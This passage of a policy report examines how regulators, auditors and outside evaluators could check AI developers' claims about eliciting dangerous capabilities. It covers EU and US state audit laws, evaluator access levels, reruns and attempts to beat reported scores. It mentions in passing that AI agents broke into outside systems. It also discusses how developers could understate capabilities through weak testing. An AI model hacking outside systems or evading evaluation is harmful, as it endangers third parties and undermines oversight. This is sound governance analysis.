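There also appears to be no harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models, and no official guidance on how much elicitation is enough. The AI Office could fill some of the gap, since the European Commission lists developing evaluation tools, methods and benchmarks among the office's tasks. Even a short note on when signatories must fine-tune and what records they must keep would be more specific than the code.

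Staffing may limit the AI Office's ability to repeat a developer's elicitation, which takes far more work than reading the developer's account of it. About 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety when the commissioner answered a question in the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. Those employees also have to deal with incidents, security and monitoring.

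Before the powers took effect, campaigners urged the Commission to use them early. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise the appeal, as saying that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If the AI Office published its reasons for accepting or rejecting one developer's case for not fine-tuning, every other signatory would have a much better idea of what "state of the art" requires for elicitation.

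## American audit laws and embedded evaluators

The European Commission can demand a developer's test records and evaluate the model itself. The United States has no federal law of this kind, but several states have passed their own, and Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Under most of these laws, an auditor measures a developer's testing against the developer's own policy or a method the auditor proposes. None appears to specify how hard a tester must try to elicit a dangerous ability.

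| Law | Key dates | Must a developer have an audit? | What an auditor would measure testing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | No | No auditor; the developer writes its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed March 2026, in force from January 2027 | No | No auditor; a state office can write further rules |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No, it sets up a pilot | Risk standards set by the state |
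| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | The Act's requirements and the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026, criteria due by January 2028 | No | Methods the verifier proposes and the state accepts |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026, registration from January 2029 | No, but auditors must register | Industry standards where they exist, and the developer's own protocols |

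### Laws that leave audits optional

California's SB 53 set the pattern for American laws on frontier AI. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), it mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office and report serious incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to assess dangerous capabilities, its use of third parties, and its approach to "industry-consensus best practices". There is no industry consensus on fine-tuning, so a developer could meet that last requirement without committing to any fine-tuning.

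The legislature goes further in its findings, where it says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act contains almost the same sentence. A court might use these words to interpret the law, but they describe the legislators' intent and don't require any particular test.

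Earlier drafts of New York's AI safety law required a third-party audit, but the final law doesn't, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The state could still add rules on testing, because the law gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it has experience writing technical rules for companies.

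Other states have tried to create a new kind of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that a government recognises as competent to assess AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws and bills that would create IVOs. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have some stake in the outcome. In Connecticut's pilot, the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

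Connecticut's approach could in principle produce a common requirement, because the state sets the standards. But a standard for acceptable risk need not specify how to test for that risk. If the state declared that a system must not help novices make a weapon, an IVO would still have to decide how much fine-tuning to try before concluding that the system meets the standard.

California's SB 813 leaves more to the verifier. Applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for approving applicants by January 1, 2028. An earlier version of the bill included audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not contain that phrase. Instead, the agency will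 convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

Suppose the agency approves two IVOs, one that tests models with prompts and tools and another that also fine-tunes them. In the invented case of the 100 cyber tasks, the developer's model would score 38 with the first IVO, below the developer's threshold of 50, and 56 with the second, above it. SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, so the developer could choose the first IVO or none. The agency could refuse to approve weak methods, or withdraw approval for "failures to adhere to appropriate standards", but it would first have to decide what those standards were.

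A developer would have a reason to choose carefully. If somebody sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A weak test could help the company in court, although the plaintiff could bring evidence that it was weak.

AB 1405, which California's governor signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law must register. They must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). No appropriate standard is available for elicitation, so the condition removes most of the duty in that area.

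The auditor's report must describe whether the company "has implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols". It must also list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access. If an auditor hired to judge elicitation couldn't fine-tune the model, the auditor would probably have to disclose this. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

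### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Apart from the audit, the Act is broadly similar to the California and New York laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

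Illinois's audit duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by a rough estimate, which is less than a tenth of that threshold. The duty may therefore not cover many open-weight models, although attackers can fine-tune these most easily.

A company covered by the Act must hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires the company to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. The company chooses the thresholds and the tests, and the auditor checks that the company followed its framework.

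The 100 cyber tasks show how different this is from checking that the elicitation was adequate.

| What the framework promises | What the testers do | Score | Likely audit finding | Known ability missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with prompts and tools | Prompts and tools | 38 | Complied | 18 points |
| Fine-tune every new model | Prompts and tools, because time ran out | 38 | Material deviation | 18 points |
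| Make a "significant effort" to assess risk | Prompts and tools | 38 | Depends on how the auditor reads the phrase | 18 points |
| Fine-tune every new model | Prompts, tools and fine-tuning | 56 | Complied | None |

Both companies ran the same tests and missed the same ability, but only the one that broke its promise to fine-tune gets a critical report. The other never made that promise, so its report is clean. To criticise it, an auditor would have to say that its framework should have required fine-tuning, and the Act contains no such requirement.

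An auditor could go further by using the clause on best practices, which requires the framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers fine-tuned their models for safety tests, an auditor could ask why this company didn't. At present the company could reply that guidance leaves fine-tuning optional.

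The section of the Act that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the company fine-tuned the model, saw it solve 56 tasks, and published only the score of 38 as evidence that the model was below the threshold. An auditor could reasonably call that misleading. If the company never fine-tuned the model, it has no higher score to disclose, and the Act protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law is therefore better at catching a company that conceals a high score than one that avoids getting it. A cynical company might conclude that it is legally safer not to run the stronger test.

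Another clause suggests that legislators may have expected more than a check on compliance. Illinois can accept a federal regime in place of its own if that regime requires audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least substantially equivalent to its own. This implies that the Illinois audit covers the assessment itself. But the clause on the audit's scope mentions only compliance, so a company that objected to an auditor's broader reading could cite the more direct text.

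The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Auditing standards normally cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent. They can help an auditor establish that a fine-tuning run took place, but they are little help in deciding whether 200 training examples were enough.

### What a compliance audit could still find

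A compliance check would have been useful in some of the earlier disputes. Adler couldn't tell from public reports whether OpenAI had kept its 2023 promise to test fine-tuned versions. An auditor under SB 315 gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. An auditor with the training records could probably have answered Adler's question in a few days.

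The same access might have helped in the gpt-oss review, when OpenAI did not share its internal thresholds for "High" capability with METR. Without seeing such thresholds, an auditor can hardly check whether a company followed its own rule for classifying models.

Access to materials may not include access to the model, though. The Act doesn't mention running the model, removing its refusals or training it. A company could argue that an auditor needs only records and interviews to check compliance, and would need the model only to repeat the tests. The company can also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking, to protect trade secrets and security.

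The audit is also annual and not tied to model releases, so a model could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor looks at how the company tested it. Companies must have a framework and have it audited starting on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors will have only a short period of compliance to examine.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. Elicitation methods could be among the first details it redacts, since it may regard a good scaffold or training set as a trade secret.

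The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that, and less than METR's upper figure of $2 million for one thorough evaluation. Bad publicity from a critical audit may matter more.

Fines for breaking a framework give companies another reason to promise little, and an auditor makes a broken promise more likely to be noticed. Illinois does make promises harder to withdraw, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company deleted a promise to fine-tune, it would have to explain why, and others could dispute the explanation. The rule doesn't require companies that never made the promise to explain why they didn't.

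### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals from 2026 would make audits more frequent and put a federal agency in charge of the auditors. Neither had become law by October.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* is a discussion draft from June, so nobody has introduced it as a bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have IVOs audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license most of them. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An IVO that carelessly missed one of a model's abilities might lose its licence, but the people harmed couldn't sue it.

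The FRONTIER AI Act has got slightly further, as members of both parties introduced it in Congress in July. It would require very large developers to have IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. It would also ask CAISI to develop frameworks and standards for evaluating AI.

That last provision comes closest to filling the gap, because a federal body would write test methods that licensed auditors could apply. If the bill passed, Illinois might accept the federal audits as equivalent, so one set of methods could serve both state and federal audits. But CAISI's existing guidance on benchmark testing was still a draft in July, and it covers a simpler subject than fine-tuning a model for a dangerous task. Requiring a federal body to write standards would therefore probably not produce one on elicitation quickly.

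Anthropic has sent Congress its own draft bill. Kalkar and colleagues criticise it because the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people. Under such a rule, the government would have no ground to intervene if weak elicitation failed to bring out a model's dangerous ability.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm thinks the California and New York laws could both be challenged. Illinois's law is more demanding than either, so it could be too.

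### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, while legislators worked on outside audits, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embed" independent evaluators in their companies, with access to models before release and "employee-like" privileges, as Kalkar and colleagues report. The companies did so under growing public and political pressure after AI agents broke into outside systems in a series of incidents.

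It isn't clear whether "employee-like" access includes fine-tuning, because some employees of an AI company can train its models and many others can't. An evaluator who can read internal documents and question staff could find out whether the company fine-tuned a model and how hard it tried. But they could only find out what more fine-tuning would reveal if they had permission to train the model and the computing power to do it.

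Even without that permission, embedding could solve some problems that outside testers have had. METR had about ten days with o1-preview and ran out of time while the scores were still rising. An evaluator present throughout a model's development could start months earlier. They could also see abandoned experiments and any specialised versions the company built for its own use.

Anthropic then arranged with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up a full evaluation practice. Accenture has far more staff than a nonprofit such as METR, which could help with slow work such as building training sets. But its staff may have less experience eliciting dangerous abilities and could miss easy ways to raise a score.

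Under AB 1405, a registered auditor can't audit an assessment that it materially designed or carried out for the company. If Accenture designed Anthropic's elicitation under this arrangement, another auditor would have to do any California audit of that work. Licensed accounting firms can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

Kalkar and colleagues write that tensions over publishing findings threaten evaluators' independence, and that limited information and time raise doubts about the quality of their work. A mild case of tension over publication arose in the gpt-oss review, when METR removed a passage at OpenAI's request. The stakes are higher with an embedded evaluator, because the evaluator will know more and the company will have more to keep confidential.

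Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing in layers. The company and a public oversight body would get the full report, and everybody else would get a formal statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. The public could then learn that nobody had fine-tuned the model during elicitation, but would not learn how to do it. Neither developer has to accept such a system, since the commitments are voluntary.

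The September 2026 White House accord between the government and AI companies is also voluntary, so a company that signed it and then tested its models weakly would not be breaking a law.

### Whether to audit before a standard exists

Supporters of early audits can point out that outsiders currently know little. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Even a narrow audit could show that a company skipped a test it had promised or disregarded its own threshold.

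A standard could also take a long time, as NIST's unfinished drafts suggest. Meanwhile, audits would produce evidence that could help in writing one. Under SB 813, each IVO must send the state an annual summary of its methods, starting at least a year after its approval. If several IVOs reported that fine-tuning had changed their conclusions, regulators would have a good argument for requiring fine-tuning. But the first summaries probably won't arrive before 2029.

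Opponents in both states said that auditors had no firm standard to apply. In Illinois, TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The sponsors then added rules on who could do an audit and what it should include, and LegiScan lists Curran as a co-sponsor from May 27, two weeks after his complaint. The new rules still didn't give auditors a measure of adequate elicitation.

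In California, a representative of the state's Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because auditing lacked objective standards, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. She warned that creating a register of auditors without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits with audited financial statements. That comparison helps the Chamber's case more than the coalition's, because financial auditors can check reported profits against detailed accounting rules, while AI auditors have no equivalent rules for capability scores.

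The Chamber and TechNet represent businesses that would rather not pay for audits, but the danger they describe is real. A company with a clean report can tell customers, courts and legislators that independent auditors examined its safety testing. Few of them will notice that the auditors only compared the testing with the company's own policy. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that if the developer decides what evidence an IVO sees, the IVO is only "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They also worry that evaluators and company staff come from the same small professional circle and tend to think alike. If so, an auditor may not question a method that everyone in that circle uses.

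On balance, the compliance audits seem worth starting, because it is useful to know when a company has broken a promise, even one that was too weak. They would do harm if people treated them as evidence of what a model can do. An auditor could reduce that risk by writing, for example, that the company followed its framework, that the framework didn't require fine-tuning, and that nobody tested whether fine-tuning would take the model over the threshold.

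Illinois requires auditors to describe their method and the information they reviewed, but not to list what they left out, though they may do so voluntarily. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose limitations, but only on matters within the audit's scope. An auditor hired only to check compliance could therefore say that the adequacy of the tests was out of scope.

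## Ways to check a developer's claim

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 38 of 100 cyber tasks, below the threshold of 50, and adds, "We used state-of-the-art elicitation." Outsiders have no standard to compare the claim with, but they can still check much of it, such as whether the testers removed the model's refusals and whether another team can get a much higher score from the same model.

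The table lists five checks, starting with the weakest. The times and costs are rough guesses, except for the month and the $2 million, which are METR's figures for a full evaluation.

| Check | Access it needs | Cost | A false claim it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the published report | None | A few hours | The testers used only a version that refuses, and the developer disclosed this | Anything the developer left out or misdescribed |
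| Inspecting methods and transcripts | Internal reports, training records and logs | Days or weeks of expert time | The testers fine-tuned the model, and the developer left out the higher score | Methods that nobody on the team tried |
| Running the test again | The same model, tasks, scaffold and settings | About as much computation as the first test, plus engineers' time | The developer ran the test several times and published the lowest score | Weak elicitation, because the second team would copy it |
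| Trying to beat the score | A version without refusals, ideally with fine-tuning | About a month and up to $2 million | The testers missed an easy way to reach 56 | Methods that neither team knows |
| Comparing a forecast with later results | A written forecast and continued access to the model | Little extra money, but a year or more of waiting | The developer said nobody would soon do much better, and somebody did | Successes that attackers keep secret |

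### Reading the published report

Readers can check a developer's claim about elicitation only if the developer describes what the testers did, rather than reporting just the claim and the score.

The best figures on how often such details are missing come from academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research, for papers about language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 records, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. A DeepSeek model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and also from the full text where it could access it (4,766 papers). To check this method, the researchers coded a sample of papers themselves.

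| Detail | Share of full-text papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that have a reasoning mode | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

The last figure is improving slowly, from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Reporting is also incomplete in leading journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier study of 159 medical papers in such journals, which found that 96.9% gave the model's version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access.

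These figures cover academic work, so they don't show how often OpenAI or Google leaves out the same details. They also come from the quarter of papers with readable full text, which may not be typical. A paper that omits a setting may still describe a careful test. But most academics have less to gain from a low score than a developer waiting to release a model, and they still leave out most of what a reader would need, so developers probably won't disclose much more unless someone requires them to.

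Gringras and Salahshoor also show how much the missing details could matter. They start with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and estimate that nine downgrades, such as turning off reasoning and removing tools, would lower it to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps use direct comparisons on that benchmark, and all three also switch to an older model, so the example overstates the effect of settings alone.

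### Rules for what to report

STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers reports on chemical and biological evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a template that helps developers describe their methods and results more thoroughly without publishing anything dangerous. This is hard in biology. Full transcripts could reveal whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, but they could also contain information about specific pathogens. A training set that greatly improves a model's help with weapons would be excellent evidence of strong elicitation, but it would be too dangerous to publish.

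*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends three kinds of evidence: what the model can do without safeguards, how often it refuses dangerous requests with safeguards in place, and how easily people can bypass those safeguards. The paper, by Dillon Bowen and his colleagues at FAR.AI, shows why one result isn't enough. They gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that seldom trigger refusals, then 39 versions that were more openly dangerous.

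| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who saw only the refusal results would think o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about equally safe, although o1 was far more capable in chemistry. The models are old and 39 questions is a small sample, so the example is weak evidence about current products, but it shows how a company can mislead readers by reporting only one of the two results.

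The proposal also deals with vague wording. Companies had described test versions as "low-refusal" or "without guardrails" without defining either term, and some supposedly unguarded models still refused requests. Bowen and his colleagues would require a version that at least complies with every request it can fulfil, and ideally one that shows everything the model can do. A company without such a version would have to make one. Bowen and his colleagues don't specify how much prompting or fine-tuning would reveal all of a model's abilities, and they accept that the results are lower bounds.

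One proposed public minimum would let companies report only whether a model crossed a threshold. This would keep dangerous details private but remove nearly all the evidence about elicitation. For example, if a model scored below a threshold of 50 but fine-tuning could raise its score to 56, the public would learn only that it was below the threshold.

These rules apply after the test, when a developer already knows which details look good. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that testers publish their plan first, as researchers often do in medicine and psychology. Testers set their goals, design the evaluation and plan the work, then register the plan before they start. They can change it later but must document and justify the change. Two of the ten people who wrote the protocol work at the EU's AI Office, though that doesn't make it official guidance.

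A registered plan for elicitation might specify 200 correct demonstrations, three training runs and 20 million tokens per attempt. If the final report describes 50 demonstrations and one training run, readers can see that the testers did less than they planned and can judge the explanation. Registering the plan would also make it harder for testers to omit a fine-tuning result because it was too high.

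Carro and colleagues worry mainly about developers who make their systems look good by publishing only their best results. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score looks good, so a developer could mislead readers by omitting high scores or by making little effort to elicit the abilities. Pre-registering the test plan helps with both problems, but not if the plan itself is weak, since a developer could faithfully follow a plan that includes only prompting.

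Testers can't know in advance which prompt or scaffold will work, but they can still register a budget, a list of methods to try and a rule for when to stop. PREP-Eval is meant for any kind of AI evaluation, so it is unlikely to specify the right budget or stopping rule for a biology test.

Readers also need to know what the test was for. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to state why they developed an evaluation, which risks it covers and in what context the results apply. "State-of-the-art elicitation" may fairly describe a test meant to represent a novice using a chatbot, but may be a poor description if the attacker is a team that can train the model.

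### Inspecting methods and transcripts

An inspector with the company's records can check whether its report omitted anything. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail a company could share about its own tests. It could give yes-or-no assurances, it could describe its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, or it could hand over full reports, thresholds and transcripts.

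OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance takes little effort and gives outsiders a specific statement to hold the company to. But METR could not have learned from it that an internal team had tried fine-tuning and reached a score of 56. An inspector would need the training records to find that out.

Transcripts show whether refusals and bugs lowered the score, and METR's guidelines call for a reviewer to check every failed run for them. But 100 tasks with twelve attempts at each produce 1,200 transcripts, so an inspector may have to take a sample. If bugs and refusals caused 10% of the failures, a random sample of 30 failed runs would include at least one such case about 96% of the time. Estimating how common they are takes more reading, because finding three in 30 shows only that the true share is probably between 2%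 and 27%. The inspector also has to choose the sample, because the company could pick runs without these problems.

The AEF-1 standard (Stosz and colleagues, 2025), from a network of independent evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, describes "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, they should also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities.

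AEF-1 recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. This recommendation, like OpenAI's narrower promise of April 2025, doesn't cover a developer that keeps its weights private and sells no fine-tuning. The evaluator could still argue that access without fine-tuning isn't "sufficient" for finding hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues complain that neither AEF-1 nor the EU's code of practice makes clear when each kind of access is necessary.

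It isn't clear who has adopted the standard. Transluce's announcement of the network's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised "a new standard for independent evaluations", presumably AEF-1, and listed speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and other organisations. Speaking at a launch doesn't commit an organisation to the standard, and a developer would also have to agree to the conditions.

### Running the test again

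To repeat a developer's test, a second team needs the same version of the model, the same tasks and scaffold, and the same settings. Carro and colleagues cite a review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run scripts for reproducing the published results. Developers also replace their models often, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after a newer one comes out.

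A second team's score will rarely match the developer's exactly. If a model had a 38% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about seven points. If the developer reported 38 and a second team scored 47, the gap would be only weak evidence against the developer's claim. If both teams attempted every task five times, the standard error would fall to about three points, and the same gap would be hard to explain by chance.

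Some forms of access reduce the work needed to check a claim. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who can only ask the question would need about 230 attempts to estimate that chance with a standard error of three percentage points. With access to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token, the evaluator can often read the chance directly. Log-probabilities are much less useful for long hacking tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what the tools return.

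When a second team reruns a developer's test, even a perfect match in results proves only that the developer reported its procedure honestly. If the original testers used a poor scaffold, the second team will use it too and get the same low score. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists several purposes for third-party assessments, including confirming a developer's claims and adding independence of method. Rerunning the test helps confirm the claims, but evaluators have to use their own methods to add independence.

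### Letting another team try to beat the score

One team with a better method can disprove a developer's claim about what a model can't do, even if many readers found it convincing. With the Naptime scaffold, for example, GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on CyberSecEval 2 than it had in the first published results. METR's guidelines recommend having another team try to beat the developer's result, but treat this as an ideal rather than a condition for finishing the evaluation.

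A higher score from the second team doesn't always mean that the developer's claim was false. If the second team used a technique that came out six months after the original test, the original testers may well have used the best methods available. The second team should use only methods from the time of the original test if the goal is to judge the testers' honesty or competence, and every method it has if the goal is to judge whether the model is safe now. Developers and critics could easily argue about different questions, so an examiner should decide beforehand which one the contest is meant to answer.

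If the second team fails to beat the score, the result is only as good as the team. A group that has already recovered hidden abilities from planted models would be more convincing than one with no such record. It would also need enough access to try. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, the model's written reasoning, a helpful-only version, versions from earlier in training, and safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Internal signals and gradients, and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective |
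| The developer's own tests | Assertions about results and elicitation | A detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching term in the EU code, as Charnock and colleagues read it | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues class Level 2 access, which includes fine-tuning, as the state of the art. By that measure, a developer whose outside evaluators could not fine-tune the model gave them less than state-of-the-art access. But the EU has not endorsed the levels, and the researchers based them on public information, which may leave out arrangements that companies keep private. They chose Level 2 because developers have already offered most of its parts at some point. OpenAI, for example, has let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own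 data. The researchers also think companies could offer Level 2 now, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried the full internal access of Level 3 on a closed model.

The access evaluators received also fell short of Level 1 in at least one respect. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, while Charnock and colleagues treat 20 business days as the minimum. In a week, evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't build a new scaffold or repeat failed tests. Deeper access saves some time because log-probabilities reduce the number of runs needed, but fine-tuning takes additional time.

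The levels don't match the order of the checks. Inspecting full transcripts requires the information in Level 3, while a serious attempt to beat the score by fine-tuning requires only the model access in Level 2. Charnock and colleagues say companies can mix levels, so a developer that is nervous about sharing its records could let a second team train the model without showing that team how its own staff did it.

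One proposal would give outsiders Level 1 access for small updates and low-risk models, and deeper access for models with large jumps in ability. But somebody has to judge the size of the jump first. If a developer's weak elicitation makes a new model look like a small update, outsiders get only Level 1 access, nobody outside the company fine-tunes the model, and the mistake goes uncorrected. One way to catch such mistakes would be to give outsiders Level 2 access to at least a random selection of supposedly minor updates.

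### Comparing a forecast with later results

A developer could publicly predict how much better others will do with its model. For instance, it might be 90% confident that nobody will solve more than 45 of the 100 tasks with the model within a year, on a budget of $1 million. If a university group solves 56 in the third month, the developer's limit was too low by at least 11 tasks. Such a forecast tests the guess about further elicitation that METR's procedure includes in a score.

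One failed forecast might be bad luck, so a record of several is better evidence. If a developer makes ten such forecasts, each with 90% confidence, about one should fail. If its confidence were justified and the forecasts were independent, four or more would fail only about 1.3% of the time, so a developer with that many failures should be using larger safety margins.

A developer's forecast can be checked against later results only if somebody tries to beat it and publishes the result. Few people will spend $1 million on that without a reason, and a criminal who succeeds won't report it. A year with no published result that beats the forecast is therefore weak evidence that the developer was right. Outsiders also need the original tasks, or a third party that keeps the tasks secret and scores each attempt.

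Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so access is easy. The EU's code may help with closed models. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring signatories, as part of monitoring after release, to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' written reasoning. Evaluators could then try new prompts and scaffolds on a model that the developer tested months earlier, though they could not necessarily fine-tune it.

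This check happens too late to prevent a bad release, and if the weights are open, the release can't be reversed. The check is mainly useful for judging how much to trust the developer's next estimate.

### Security, cost and independence

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it for a cyberattack. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and someone who evaluates models for several companies could accidentally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak unlikely but accept that deeper access makes it more harmful.

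A company can reduce the security risks of outside testing by controlling how evaluators work. It can let them fine-tune and query a model through its own servers, so the weights never leave the company, or invite them to its offices. It can also give them temporary accounts, show them only the information they need, log what they do and have them sign nondisclosure agreements. Other industries already use many of these measures. Newer tools such as secure enclaves go further by letting people compute on data they can't see. But these tools are still slow for large models and awkward to use, so evaluators will mostly depend on the older measures for now.

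A company may also have results that are too dangerous to publish. Bowen and his colleagues propose that it send full methods and results to a government institute, which would then write a public summary. They also propose that the company give government agencies the version without safeguards, so that officials could test the claims themselves. Readers would have to trust the institute, but it has less reason than the developer to prefer a low score.

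Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too, because people can't fully trust an evaluation without it. A developer that can read the evaluators' questions could train its next model on them, or prepare a reply before the evaluation ends. Keeping those questions private conflicts with the logging that Charnock and colleagues recommend for security. A possible compromise is to log which files and functions an evaluator used, but not what they asked the model.

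Part of the cost is staff, because someone at the company has to set up the access, answer questions and watch for leaks, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person and standard terms, so that evaluators and companies don't have to negotiate each time. A longer evaluation can also delay the release, and the model may change so much in those 20 days that evaluators end up testing a different version from the one users get. If so, at least the main results need rechecking on the final version.

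Evaluators also have a reason to please a developer that pays them to check its claims. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Evaluators would then depend less on pleasing any one company. However, outsiders would need to choose the evaluators, because the Forum's members are the companies being assessed and could collectively favour lenient ones.

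A regulator with its own right of access wouldn't need the developer's goodwill. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft EU rule that would let the European Commission inspect a model's weights and the computers that run it, and give it every level of access that the developer's employees have. The AI Act mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The rule was still a draft in April 2026. If the final version keeps these powers and the AI Office can find people with the necessary skill, it could try to beat a developer's score with the same access the developer's own testers had.

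## Why no standard exists and what one could require

The lack of an elicitation standard has technical, institutional and commercial explanations. These are compatible but point to different remedies. If the science is the obstacle, a standard has to wait for research, but if the obstacle is that no organisation has taken on the job of writing one, an organisation could start now.

### What the science rules out

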